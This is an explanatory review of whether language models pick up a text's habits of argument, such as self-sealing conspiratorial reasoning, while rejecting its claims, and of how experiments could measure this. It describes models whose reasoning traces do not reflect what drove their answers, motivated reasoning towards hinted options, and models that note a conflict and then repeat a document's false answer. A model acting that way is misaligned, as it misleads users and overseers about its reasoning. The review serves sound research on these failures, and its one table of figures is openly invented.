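# Do language models pick up habits of argument from their context while rejecting its claims?

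## What epistemic style is and what its transfer would look like

A language model writes text by continuing the text it receives. Its context is everything it receives before it answers, including instructions, documents, earlier turns of the conversation and its own earlier output. Much of this material argues for something. Writers may weigh both sides, mention only the facts that support their case, or explain every objection away. A model could adopt a writer's way of arguing even while rejecting every claim in the text.

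In a hypothetical case, a user gives a model an article claiming that a town's water treatment makes people ill. Several laboratories have tested the water and found nothing wrong, but the article presents each negative study as proof of a cover-up. The user asks whether the article is right, and the model says its claim is false. The user then asks whether a new bus lane in another town hurt shop sales, and the model says it did. When the user supplies figures showing that sales held steady, the model dismisses them as manipulated, although nothing suggests tampering. The article didn't mention buses or shops. If it caused the dismissal, the model picked up the article's habit of argument while rejecting its claim.

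### Epistemic styles in people

The term "epistemic style" for such a habit comes from philosophy. *Epistemic Styles* (Flores, 2021) sets out to explain why people respond differently to the same evidence, and why one person responds differently on different occasions. Flores defines an epistemic style as a way of interacting with evidence that expresses a unified set of "epistemic parameters". Interacting with evidence includes gathering it, asking questions and thinking up explanations, as well as changing one's mind.

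Philosophers had mostly studied these parameters one at a time. An evidential threshold is how much evidence a person needs before revising a belief. A trust policy determines how much credit the person gives each source. Some people find a statistical survey more persuasive than a first-hand report, and others do the reverse. People also differ in how they value gaining truths against avoiding errors. Some would accept 101 true beliefs that came with 100 false ones, while others would rather have no new beliefs. They also weigh the merits of a theory differently, with some preferring few assumptions and others accepting many to fit more of the data.

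Flores argues that people can treat evidence differently even when they share the same beliefs about the topic. She accepts that different beliefs explain many cases, such as two diners who split a bill differently because they disagree about who should pay for what. But she also describes a gritty person and a defeatist who both believe that they will succeed and agree about what success depends on. The gritty person gives up the belief only after a great deal of bad news, while the defeatist gives it up at the first small setback. Since they have the same evidence and the same beliefs about the topic, the difference is explained by how much evidence each needs before giving up the belief.

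A threshold could itself be called a belief, a tacit one about how much evidence is enough. Flores leaves that open, since a belief about how to treat evidence would still not be a belief about the topic. The objection does matter for the bus lane example. If both stories had concerned the same council, the model might have learned from the article that this council lies, and treated the sales figures as doubtful for that reason. Claim content (what a text asserts to be true, as distinct from how it argues) would then have affected the model's response to a second question. Setting the bus lane story in another town makes that explanation much weaker.

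Flores's examples of epistemic styles all combine a threshold for changing one's mind with other habits. Gritty people, for instance, often also explain away setbacks, give less credit to those who doubt them and keep their attention on signs of success. In the paranoid style, a label she takes from the historian Richard Hofstadter, people readily think of conspiratorial explanations, trust informal sources over the mainstream press and have uniformly high thresholds for changing their minds. The rationalist style, cultivated by the community around the online forum LessWrong, combines Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities by a fixed rule as evidence arrives) with enthusiasm for statistics, a readiness to change one's mind and some wariness of personal testimony. So one dismissed set of sales figures does not show that a model has taken up the paranoid style. The style should also appear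 in what information the model requests, which sources it relies on and which explanations it offers.

Philosophers who study intellectual virtues and vices call all this character, but Flores objects on empirical grounds. A character trait has to show itself across a wide range of conditions, but social psychologists have found that mild social pressure, mood and the framing of a question all have substantial effects on behaviour. People tend to be exploratory in a good mood and critical and attentive to detail in a bad one. The same person reasons differently in a philosophy seminar than in a bar. Different people also respond differently to the same setting, so Flores does not attribute their behaviour to the setting alone. In her account, the setting prompts a person to take up a style, and the style then shapes how they handle evidence. She adds that the style a person takes up is in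 general sensitive to the styles of those around them, and that people often develop the paranoid style through immersion in conspiracist communities.

People may also resist changing their epistemic style. *In persuasion, ignore style at your peril* (2025), a short essay for general readers from Cardiff University, describes styles as often central to people's sense of who they are, so that dropping one can mean losing one's group. A language model has no social group to lose, so if anything preserves its usual way of handling evidence when it reads a strange article, it is presumably the model's training.

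Flores wrote about people, who have values and preferences. The discussion below doesn't require a model to have either, only a fairly unified way of gathering, weighing and responding to evidence, which it can adopt or drop depending on the setting. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gives some reason to think that models differ in how they handle evidence. It uses 500 scenarios to test which information shapes a model's judgement when sources disagree. Some models relied on a source's track record, while others responded more to where the evidence had originally come from, when the events took place, or merely the order of presentation. A model could also identify a cue correctly without letting it affect the judgement. These results measure how models handle evidence, not only their opinions, and are especially relevant to Flores's trust policies. Style transfer, then,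 is a change in how a model handles evidence, caused by the epistemic style of its context.

### Reasoning towards a fixed conclusion

Psychologists have names for several of the habits that might transfer. The best known is motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants a particular answer. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes matter more without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgements to others. These participants relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes.

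People with a directional goal search their memory for beliefs and inference rules that would support the conclusion they want, and do not notice that the search is lopsided. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures. In Kunda's account, however, people reach the desired conclusion only if they can assemble a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and so they maintain what she calls an "illusion of objectivity". Motivated reasoning will therefore usually look like ordinary reasoning, with premises and evidence in the expected places.

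Both kinds of goal are motives, and some psychologists have said that all reasoning is motivated. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, note that most researchers now use "motivated reasoning" only for cases where directional goals dominate. This narrower sense also fits language models if we define it without reference to wanting, as reasoning steered towards a conclusion fixed in advance. An instruction, a hint or an answer the model has already given could fix that conclusion.

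Kunda describes a difficulty with this idea that was raised in the debates of the 1970s. A person may reach a flattering conclusion without being motivated to, because their existing beliefs made it seem more likely. Similarly, if a model's training gave it good grounds to think that bus lanes hurt trade, some doubt about figures showing the opposite would be ordinary caution. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore stress that one has to know what an unbiased judgement would look like before calling another one biased.

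Selective evidence is the narrower habit of seeking, citing or crediting mainly the evidence that favours one side. A model that mentions three shops that lost trade after the bus lane opened, and leaves out seven that gained, is using evidence selectively. This may happen because the model is defending a conclusion, or only because the documents in its context covered the shops that lost trade.

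Unfalsifiable framing goes further by presenting a view so that no evidence could count against it. The water article shows how. Suppose a laboratory would report clean water nine times in ten if the water were harmless, and three times in ten if it were harmful. A clean report is then three times as likely if the water is harmless, so a reader who sees one should divide the odds of harm by three. But if the reader also assumes that the authorities suppress every bad result, they should expect clean reports from harmful water at least as often as from harmless water, and a clean report can no longer lower the odds of harm.

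The author goes further and counts clean reports as evidence of harm. Anyone who does that must count a damning report as evidence against it, since a successful cover-up would have prevented that report. If the author would also count a damning report as evidence of harm, the reader can learn nothing about the theory from either result.

Suspecting a cover-up is sometimes reasonable. Real conspirators do hide evidence, and scientists sometimes blame a faulty instrument before they give up a good theory. But each time someone explains away evidence like this, their theory becomes less plausible. A plot involving every laboratory is harder to believe than one involving a single official, and an author who keeps enlarging the plot without taking this into account has stopped responding to evidence.

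### The traits of conspiratorial thinking

Psychologists have a checklist for this family of habits. Lewandowsky and Cook (2020), in *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook*, list seven traits of conspiratorial thinking under the acronym CONSPIR:

- Contradictory: holding ideas that cannot both be true, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her own death.
- Overriding suspicion: doubting the official account so completely that nothing outside the theory can gain belief.
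- Nefarious intent: assuming that the supposed conspirators always have bad motives.
- Something must be wrong: giving up particular ideas when they become untenable, but never the conviction that the official account rests on deception.
- Persecuted victim: seeing oneself as both the target of organised persecution and the hero who resists it.
- Immune to evidence: reading evidence against the theory as the conspirators' own work.
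- Re-interpreting randomness: treating small accidents as parts of the plot.

Lewandowsky and Cook call the sixth trait self-sealing. Their example is a politician suspected of misusing a private email server. The FBI investigates and clears the politician, and the believer concludes that the FBI is part of the plot. To the believer, stronger exonerating evidence means that the conspirators are working harder to make people accept their version, so it supports the theory more than weak evidence would. *ConspirED* (Bates, Glockner and colleagues, 2025) collects snippets from online conspiracy articles, including one that applies this reasoning to vaccine studies: "The more they push their so-called 'evidence,' the deeper the conspiracy goes."

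Bates and colleagues, who also tested how language models handle such texts, labelled their snippets with six traits instead of seven because they could seldom tell "something must be wrong" apart from overriding suspicion in actual writing. They use the traits to describe how someone argues, whether or not the conclusion is true, and note that some conspiracy theories, including Watergate, proved accurate. Immunity to evidence, overriding suspicion and the reinterpretation of accidents are ways of handling evidence. Nefarious intent and the persecuted victim have more to do with the story and its characters, and a model could reproduce both in its prose and still read a table of sales figures correctly.

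### Four outcomes

After reading the water article, a model may accept or reject the claim, and it may or may not take up the style.

| | Style not taken up | Style taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Claim accepted | The model says the water causes illness, and weighs the sales figures fairly. | The model says the water causes illness, and dismisses the sales figures as manipulated. |
| Claim rejected | The model says the water is safe, and weighs the sales figures fairly. | The model says the water is safe, and dismisses the sales figures as manipulated. |

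The question concerns the bottom right cell, where the model rejects the claim but takes up the style. The top right cell is harder to interpret, because a model that has come to believe official studies are widely faked has a reason, from the article's content, to suspect other official figures. For the same reason, "claim rejected" has to cover more than the headline. A model might deny that the water causes illness but still accept that officials bury awkward findings, and its suspicion of the sales figures could then be an ordinary inference from what it had read.

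Research on people provides a partial precedent. Lewandowsky and Cook warn that exposure to a conspiracy theory may do damage even among people who do not believe it. In the study they cite, a conspiracy theory about political manipulation of unemployment data lowered people's trust in government institutions, including those unconnected to the allegation, such as local schools. Trust in sources is one of Flores's parameters, so the finding is close to the bottom right cell. But it concerns trust, and does not show how the same people would have judged new evidence.

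Some survey evidence suggests that language models may accept a conspiratorial outlook more readily than specific conspiracy claims. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) reports a survey of models with no conspiratorial text in their context. Their average agreement was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public and 3.4 for statements that nothing happens by coincidence, compared with 2.2 for beliefs about UFOs. The researchers speculate that training has targeted specific beliefs, and that a general conspiratorial mindset is harder to target. These are stated opinions that nobody had tried to shift. If the speculation is right, though, a model could resist the claim about the water more strongly than the way the author argues for it.

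### Changes that resemble style transfer

A model's stance is the position it states on a question. If the article moves a model from "the bus lane did no harm" to "the bus lane hurt trade", we learn little from that shift alone about how the model treats evidence. A model can also change how it treats evidence while keeping its stance.

Two observers can assign the same probability but differ in how much they revise it after new evidence. An observer who starts with no view about a coin and sees *k* heads in *n* tosses should put the probability of heads on the next toss at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty therefore both put it at 0.5. If each then sees one more head, the first moves to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51.

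*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on nine openly available models. Each model was given 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, followed by new tosses. The researchers used the shift in the model's belief to calculate how many observations its earlier belief was worth. The correct value is 64 in both forms, but the models treated the record as worth 20 to 53 observations and the summary as worth 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When a reasoning step first wrote out the counts, the values fell between 58 and 67 in either form. So the form of a text can change how firmly a model holds an answer without changing the answer. The study varied the form of the evidence rather than the manner of an argument, so its result is about how models handle evidence and does not yet show style transfer.

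Surface style is wording, tone, hedging and formatting. After reading the water article, a model might write about "so-called figures" and what "they" want people to think, but still conclude that takings held steady. In that case, the article has changed only the model's wording. The opposite case is easier to miss. The model might dismiss the sales figures for no reason, but do so in a calm, well-hedged answer that sounds nothing like the article.

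Style transfer also differs from obedience, because it would have to happen without a stated rule. If the user tells the model to argue like the author of the article, and it does, it has followed an instruction. Such instructions can substantially change how a model handles evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave three models a written principle for weighting sources, in addition to a structured record of the evidence. The principle raised sensitivity to a source's reliability by a further 39.2 and 47.2 percentage points in the two larger models, but the smallest model showed no comparable response.

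The boundary is less clear with personas. A persona is the character a model speaks as, and either an instruction or the context can suggest it. A long article campaigning against the waterworks can lead a model to speak as a campaigner without anyone telling it to. If the model then answers the bus-lane question as that campaigner, the article's style has affected how the model handles evidence, but through a role it might drop as soon as the topic changed. On Flores's account, this could still count as an epistemic style, since people also put styles on and take them off.

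### Slanted reasoning and unfaithful traces

Many current models write out their reasoning step by step, in a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving a final answer. A trace is unfaithful when it does not reflect what actually drove the answer. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) distinguish unfaithfulness from motivated reasoning, which they describe, following Kunda, as playing up the reasons for a desired outcome and playing down the reasons against it. They observe that a trace can faithfully record reasoning that is itself motivated.

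In the bus-lane case, the model's trace might begin with its earlier claim that the lane hurt trade, followed by a search for reasons to dismiss the sales figures. If the model did reach its answer this way, the trace is accurate even though the reasoning is slanted.

A trace can also be unfaithful without slanting toward a favoured answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that miscalculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 a few lines later to find the perimeter. It did not mention the change, so its written steps did not match its computation.

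Both faults can occur together, and the terms for this case are confusing. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards one option. They call it motivated reasoning when a model switches to the hinted option and its trace justifies that option without acknowledging the hint. Their label depends on whether the answer changed, not on how the trace treated the evidence. When they searched the models' internal activity for signs of motivated reasoning, they left out traces that mention the hint. The search would therefore have excluded a model that mentioned the hint and then argued one-sidedly for the hinted option, although its reasoning would be motivated in Kunda's sense.

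### Careful styles

Careful habits of argument can transfer too. Suppose another author makes the water article's false claim but lists the negative studies, gives the size of each, and names the result that would change their mind. A model reads this, rejects the claim, and turns to the bus lane. Before answering, it asks for the previous year's takings and for figures from a street without a bus lane. If the article caused those requests, this is style transfer as much as the paranoid version is, and it belongs in the same cell of the table. Flores stays as neutral as she can on which styles are rational, and the definition is neutral too. A more painstaking style doesn't always give a better answer. Kunda describes an experiment in which people who expected to justify their judgements reasoned in more complex ways, and as a result were more inclined than others to let irrelevant details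 make their predictions less extreme.

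## How to measure style transfer separately from belief change

An article that argues badly for a false claim could affect a model through the claim or through the manner of argument. If the model later mishandles evidence about something else, an experimenter who used only that article can't tell which was responsible. The experimenter can separate the two with four articles, two for a true claim and two for a false one. For each claim, one article weighs the evidence and the other lets nothing count against the claim. The model reads one of the four and then answers a question on an unrelated topic. The experimenter then gives it sound evidence against its answer and records whether it dismisses that evidence.

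### Writing the articles

The true and false claims should be as similar as possible apart from their truth. If the false claim is that a town's water treatment makes people ill, the true claim could be that old lead pipes are contaminating a town's water. If the true claim were instead that the water is safe, every false article would be alarming and every true one reassuring. Each of the four authors should also mention a laboratory report that found nothing wrong. A balanced author explains how many homes the laboratory sampled and how far the result counts against the claim, while a self-sealing author writes that somebody paid the laboratory to find nothing.

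Length and subject matter should match too. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, faced a similar problem with machine learning papers, where bold language may come from strong results or from hype. They gave a language model each paper's methods and results and had it write the abstract as each of 30 personas, within 15 words of the original length. A second model compared pairs of abstracts and picked the one with the stronger claims. Against the real abstracts, the most cautious persona's versions won 14% of comparisons and the most assertive persona's won 94%, so rewriting can change the rhetoric greatly without changing the underlying results. Their scale measures how strong the claims sound, which is surface style, so for the water articles the judge would instead have to pick the author whose view leaves less room for counter-evidence.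 Someone also has to check that the rewrites kept the facts, which Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *Mind the Style Gap*, identify as a difficulty in evaluating them.

Even if the bus lane is in another town, a model could infer from the self-sealing articles that figures are often faked. The experimenter can guard against this by adding a self-sealing article that accuses no one, such as one claiming that people who feel well are in the early stages of the illness. This claim rules out counter-evidence just as thoroughly, but gives the model no reason to think that councils or shops invent figures. If the effect on the bus lane answers persisted with this article, a belief that figures are often faked would be an unlikely explanation.

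The experiment also needs runs with no article and runs with a neutral one of the same length, perhaps a history of a canal. Without them, a gap between the two styles could mean that the self-sealing article made the model worse or that the balanced one made it better. Almost any odd text can also disturb a model a little. Abram (2026), in *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, asked three Claude models to choose 20 guests for a dinner party, after five examples in which the answer to "think about a number" was a particular number. Numbers used as extremist codes moved one of the models, Sonnet 4.6, towards authoritarian and criminal guests. But lucky numbers and arbitrary ones also moved it in that direction, and after nonsense words it abandoned the question in about 40% of answers and wrote more nonsense. A comparison between the extremist codes and the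 bare question would have credited the whole shift to what the codes mean. (Abram measured the choice of guests, which involves no evidence.)

The counter-evidence about the bus lane also needs controls. In some runs, the sales figures that contradict the model's answer should be weak enough that a careful reader would doubt them, for example because they cover a single week in December. In other runs, equally weak figures should support the answer. A model that rejects only the contrary figures is biased towards its answer, whereas a model that rejects both has become less likely to accept figures in general.

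The same design works when the argument comes from a user's message or from a conversation the experimenter has rewritten in another style. The experimenter could also mask only the sentences that contain the self-sealing argument, to check whether those sentences matter.

### The effects and a worked example

Let B and S stand for a balanced and a self-sealing article, and T and F for a true and a false claim. BT is then the rate at which the model dismisses sound counter-evidence after the balanced article for the true claim, and likewise for BF, ST and SF. Three quantities summarise the four rates:

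- Style effect = ½ [(ST − BT) + (SF − BF)]
- Claim effect = ½ [(BF − BT) + (SF − ST)]
- Interaction = (SF − BF) − (ST − BT)

The style effect is the average change when the author argues in a self-sealing way and the claim stays the same. The claim effect is the average change when the claim is false instead of true and the style stays the same. The interaction measures whether self-sealing argument has a larger effect when the claim is false.

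No published study appears to have run this design in full, so the numbers here are invented. Each cell has 400 answers.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced article | 6% dismissed (24 answers) | 8% dismissed (32 answers) |
| Self-sealing article | 15% dismissed (60 answers) | 17% dismissed (68 answers) |

The style effect is ½ [(15 − 6) + (17 − 8)] = 9 percentage points. The claim effect is ½ [(8 − 6) + (17 − 15)] = 2 points, and the interaction is 9 − 9 = 0.

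The standard error of the style effect is half the square root of the sum of the four rates' variances, where each variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/400. This comes to about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 12. The claim effect has the same standard error, so its interval runs from about −1 to 5 and includes zero. The interaction is the difference between two differences, not their average, so its standard error is twice as large and its interval runs from about −6 to 6. The estimate of zero is therefore compatible with a fairly large interaction, and halving the interval would take four times as many answers.

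The interaction matters because two very different models can have the same style effect. If the manner of argument raised the rate from 6% to 7% for the true claim and from 8% to 25% for the false one, the style effect would still be 9 points, the average of 1 and 17. The manner of argument would then have almost no effect unless the claim was false, and we would have to ask again whether the model had come to believe part of the article. For a model that rejects a false claim, the most relevant figure is the style effect in the false column alone, which in the first example is also 9 points, with a wider interval of about 4.5 to 13.5.

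These intervals treat the 400 answers as independent, which they seldom are. Suppose each cell used 40 articles with ten answers to each, and answers to the same article had a correlation of 0.1. The variance would then be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the interval for the style effect would widen to about 5 to 13. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers added an irrelevant passage to some questions from a graduate economics exam. Their 9,027 combinations of task, model and condition came from only 60 tasks and 38 models, so they clustered their standard errors by both task and model.

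### When the model rejects the claim

Keeping only the runs in which the model rejected the false claim can bias the result, even though the question is about models that reject what they read. The model accepts or rejects the claim after reading the article, so the article can change which runs are kept.

Continuing the invented example, suppose the model rejects the false claim in all 400 runs with the balanced article, but in only 300 of the 400 with the self-sealing one. Of the 68 dismissals with the self-sealing article, 38 come from the 100 runs where it accepted the claim and 30 from the 300 where the model rejected it. If we count only the runs where the model rejected the claim, the dismissal rate is 10% with the self-sealing article and 8% with the balanced one, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2.

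After filtering, the runs with the two articles are no longer comparable. A run here is one topic, one wording of the question and one draw of the model's random sampling. The filter removed the 100 runs in which the self-sealing article persuaded the model, but left in the 100 matching runs with the balanced article, because nobody knows which they are. If those 100 runs produced all 32 dismissals seen with the balanced article, the other 300 produced none, and the effect in runs where the model rejects the claim whichever article it reads is 10 points. If they produced no dismissals, the other 300 have a dismissal rate of 10.7%, and the effect is slightly below zero. The filtered data are consistent with any effect between these two values.

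In *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) derived bounds of this kind for survey experiments, where researchers often discard participants who misremember what they read. They found the practice in 59 articles and 36 dissertations. When they repeated a survey on attitudes to nuclear strikes, keeping everyone gave noticeably different results from dropping those who failed the check. They also showed that dropping people can bias the results even when pass rates are equal, since different people may fail under each treatment. In the water experiment, the model might reject the claim in 300 runs after each article, but those 300 runs could differ between articles.

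One remedy is to copy the conversation after the article and measure rejection separately. In one copy the model says whether the claim is true, and in the other it answers the bus lane question. Neither answer enters the other copy's context, so asking whether the claim is true cannot prompt more careful reasoning about buses. This is impossible with people. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, describe the resulting dilemma with a Kenyan study of whether politicians' appeals about land work better on people who feel insecure about their own land. Asking about land security before the speech makes people think about land, and asking afterwards lets the speech influence the answer.

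A separate branch gives a rejection rate for each article, which the experimenter can report next to the style effect from all the runs. It is still not safe to discard runs, because the model forms its verdict after reading the article. The experimenter can also use the rejection rates to choose among claims. For example, if there are 50 false claims, each with a balanced and a self-sealing article, the experimenter can keep the claims that the model nearly always rejects in both versions, so that both sides of the comparison cover the same claims.

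The branch should include a question about the wider story, such as whether officials generally bury awkward findings. The answers need careful scoring, because a model can object to an article without rejecting its claim. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five models documents supporting wrong answers to questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. Some models, most visibly Gemini and Qwen, pointed out the conflict and then gave the document's answer anyway. Gemini and the two openly available models also noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation meant for the user, while Claude did the opposite. Asking for a verdict on the claim is therefore better than looking for signs of disagreement.

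The other remedy is to use only claims that the model almost always rejects. If it accepted the claim in 4 of 400 runs, leaving those out would keep a dismissal rate of 17% between 16.2% and 17.2%. The result would then apply to a narrower set of claims. Luo and colleagues found that models resisted blatantly counterfactual documents best, and followed the document in most cases on the other question sets. Claims that meet this standard will mostly be famous falsehoods, and training may have made models less likely both to accept them and to copy the way people usually argue for them.

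### What to measure in the answer

The easiest alternative to measuring a dismissal rate is to label the answer, either with a list of fallacies or with traits such as those in CONSPIR. Labels cover many habits at once and need no planted evidence. But they can also change because the wording changed, even when the model handles evidence the same way, and two recent frameworks show how easily this happens.

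Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, tested whether eight models could switch between reporting expert opinion and giving their own. They put 104 items to each model in five phrasings. The items ranged from textbook facts to matters of taste, and the phrasings included a neutral one, one asking what experts hold and one asking for the model's personal position. Four measures compare the answers:

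- Attribution rate: the number of phrases such as "I think", divided by the total number of these and of phrases such as "research shows".
- Phrasing sensitivity: how far the answer's overall meaning, represented as a list of numbers, moves between the neutral and the expert phrasing.
- Stance content density: the number of sentences that express the model's own view, divided by the total number of these and of sentences that report facts or other people's views.
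- Cross-phrasing consistency: how well the direction of the model's stance agrees across three of the phrasings.

A model's use of phrases such as "I think" can change a lot while the amount of opinion it states barely changes. When the request changed from expert opinion to personal opinion, Gemini 3.1 Pro's attribution rate rose by 0.47, but its stance content density rose by only 0.09. With the neutral phrasing, most models used almost no first-person phrases, although 27% to 48% of their counted sentences expressed a view. The two measures are still related, since models with a large change in one usually had a large change in the other (a rank correlation of 0.95, across only eight models). Because these measures cover only wording and stated opinion, they don't show whether a model's opinions rest on a fair reading of the evidence.

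Hedging is a harder case because it looks like care with evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) separates genuine epistemic markers from performed ones. "Judging by the biopsy results, the tumour may respond" counts as genuine because it includes the basis for the judgement. "Deeply nuanced" and "it depends on how one defines causation" count as performed because they sound cautious without identifying any source of doubt. Across 225 argumentative texts, language models used 0.114 performed markers per sentence, compared with 0.057 for human experts and 0.058 for other human writers. Experts used the most genuine markers (0.283 per sentence), followed by the models (0.242) and the other writers (0.182).

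Bakhshi scores how far rhetoric exceeds its support by multiplying the density of rhetorical devices by the density of performed markers, then dividing by one plus the density of genuine markers. The models scored 0.017 on average and the experts 0.009. Adding one prevents division by zero, but it also leaves genuine markers with little effect on the score. Moving from the models' density of genuine markers to the experts' lowers it by only about 3%. For the bus lane experiment, the separate densities of performed and genuine markers would be more useful than the combined score. However, even genuine markers are identified by wording, so naming a source that does not support the point can still count as one.

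Counting the evidence cited in the answer measures more directly how the model handles evidence. Suppose the experimenter supplies equally reliable records from six shops that gained after the bus lane opened and six that lost. If the model cites *f* records in favour of its conclusion and *a* against it, then (*f* − *a*)/(*f* + *a*) is 0 when the two counts are equal and 1 when every cited record favours the conclusion. A model that concludes the lane did harm and cites five losing shops and one gaining shop scores 0.67. This score measures selective citation well if the supplied records really are balanced, but it misses a model that cites all twelve and explains away the six that contradict its conclusion.

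A model's choice of what to look up shows how it gathers evidence, which none of these readouts covers. Before the model answers, the experimenter offers it a list of options, such as shop takings from a street without a bus lane, interviews with angry shopkeepers, or the names of the consultants who advised the council. The experimenter scores the choice by whether the result could have changed the model's mind. Interviews with angry shopkeepers score badly because they will probably give the same result whether or not the lane did harm. The experimenter has to work out in advance how informative each option is, and a model may choose well simply because it has read a lot about traffic studies.

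The response to a planted counter-example is the most direct readout of the lot, and allows more detail than a yes or no. If the model gives a probability before and after it sees the figures, the experimenter can compare the actual change with the right one:

Responsiveness = (log odds before − log odds after) / log(likelihood ratio)

Here "odds" means the odds that the lane did harm, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the figures are if the lane did no harm than if it did. If the ratio is 3 and the model starts at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, it should end at 50%. If it ends at 70% instead, its responsiveness is about 0.23, where 1 is correct and 0 means the figures had no effect. A negative value means that evidence against the view made the model more confident of it, as happens with a believer in a cover-up. Li and colleagues used similar reasoning in their coin-toss experiment.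 The method's weak point is that asking for a probability may itself prompt the model to reason more carefully than it otherwise would.

The experimenter could also examine the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A truth probe could check whether the model represents the water claim as false, including when it answers in character. A second probe could look for signs of self-sealing reasoning during the bus lane answer. But the article is still in the context, so the activations may carry information about its style whether or not the model uses it. Detecting the style would show only that the model has registered how the author argued. To show transfer, the experimenter would also have to change the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model handles the figures differently.

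*Wrong and More Confident* gives a reason to prefer measures of how a model uses evidence. An irrelevant passage lowered the models' accuracy and damaged the substance of their reasoning, but their answers were as coherent and well explained as before. Scores for explanation quality would have missed the damage.

### Judges and classifiers

With 1,600 answers to score, most researchers would use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output against a written rubric. The judge's mistakes matter most when its error rates differ between cells. Suppose it catches 80% of real dismissals and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. If these rates hold in every cell, the measured effect is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 times the real one, so a 9-point effect is measured as about 7 points. Now suppose the model dismisses good figures 8% of the time after either article, so there is no style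 transfer, but it writes in a suspicious tone after the self-sealing one. If the tone raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% in those cells, the researchers will measure a style effect of almost 5 points that isn't real.

The judge should therefore see the figures and the answer but not the article. The answer may still influence it. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) reports that when reasoning models were shown made-up reasoning, they repeated parts of it in their own traces, including the phrase "Many experts believe A is better". A judge could similarly adopt the argument in a confident dismissal and score the dismissal as justified.

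Agreement between two judges is only limited evidence that their scores are right. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, had one model score answers for 24 traits and a second model rescore 1,200 of them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.92 overall but ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 for single traits, so a high overall figure can hide a trait that the judges score quite differently. The researchers compared the scores with human ratings only in spot checks. Liu and Ren counted a sentence only when two judges gave it the same label, but had no human labels and no record of how often the judges disagreed. Bakhshi also used a model to annotate the texts and did not formally check it against human coders. Qiu and colleagues did compare their model judge with people, collecting 420 judgements from 42 people on 69 pairs of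 abstracts, and reported a high correlation. The water experiment would need human readers for a sample from each of the four cells, because an average over all of them could hide a judging error that looks like style transfer.

A researcher might instead train a small classifier to recognise self-sealing argument, but it may learn the topic rather than the style. Self-sealing texts are often about vaccines or secret elites, so a classifier can do well by spotting words about those topics. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured this with English translations of the Bible, which express the same passages in different styles. They define an overlap parameter, α = 1 − *I*(*C*; *S*)/*H*(*S*), where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from and *I*(*C*; *S*) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once the passage is known. α ranges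 from 0, when each translation has its own passages and the passage alone identifies the translation, to 1, when every passage appears in every translation and knowing the passage doesn't help identify the translation.

A classifier trained on two translations with no passages in common (α = 0) identified the style correctly in 94.9% of cases when the test texts also had no passages in common. When the test texts shared all their passages, accuracy fell to 55.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on fully shared passages (α = 1) stayed between about 86% and 89% whatever the overlap in the test. The researchers also tried to match passages across translations using the classifiers' internal representations. They succeeded in more than 70% of cases after training at α = 0, and in fewer than 10% after training at α = 1. These classifiers learned surface style, in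 the form of wording differences between translations, but training on shared content also applies to styles of argument. Every topic in the training set should appear in both a balanced and a self-sealing version, and the test should use topics that the classifier has never seen.

### The closest existing experiments

Luo and colleagues come closest to the crossed design. For each of 86 questions in health, psychology and economics, they had a model write a document supporting either the right answer or a plausible wrong one, then rewrite it in casual, medium and formal registers. This varies the truth of the claim independently of the register. But register is mostly surface style, since a social media post and a scientific article can argue equally well or badly. The test was also about the claim in the document, so it measured whether models disclose and correct a falsehood, not how they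 treat evidence about something else.

*To Manipulate or Not* (2026) includes persuasion style as a factor in a fully crossed design. Two models debate for 20 rounds, and the researchers vary both models, the position assigned to one side, its persuasion style and the wording of the statement, with ten debates for each of the 48 combinations. Because the study tracks opinions within a single debate, it can show whether a persuasion style shifts a model's stance, but not whether the listening model adopts that style on other topics.

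Hunter and colleagues do look at unrelated behaviour. In one of their methods, they give a model eight question-and-answer pairs that display one trait, then ask it questions designed to reveal the others. One of the 24 traits, classified as epistemic style, is how confidently the model states and defends a position relative to the evidence. Across all their methods, which also include instructions and further training, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the intended one. But the examples carry content along with the trait, and the researchers say they cannot cleanly separate the effects of the two.

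Their analysis also leaves out results based on what happened after the treatment. They excluded 24 of 240 runs because the intended trait had not moved enough. Spillover was larger where the intended trait moved further, so this probably raises the average spillover. They also discarded answers that the judge considered uninformative about a trait. If the examples make a model vaguer, the discarded answers could be the ones that changed most. Recording "uninformative" as a separate outcome would keep those answers in the comparison.

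## Copying wording, tone and the form of worked examples

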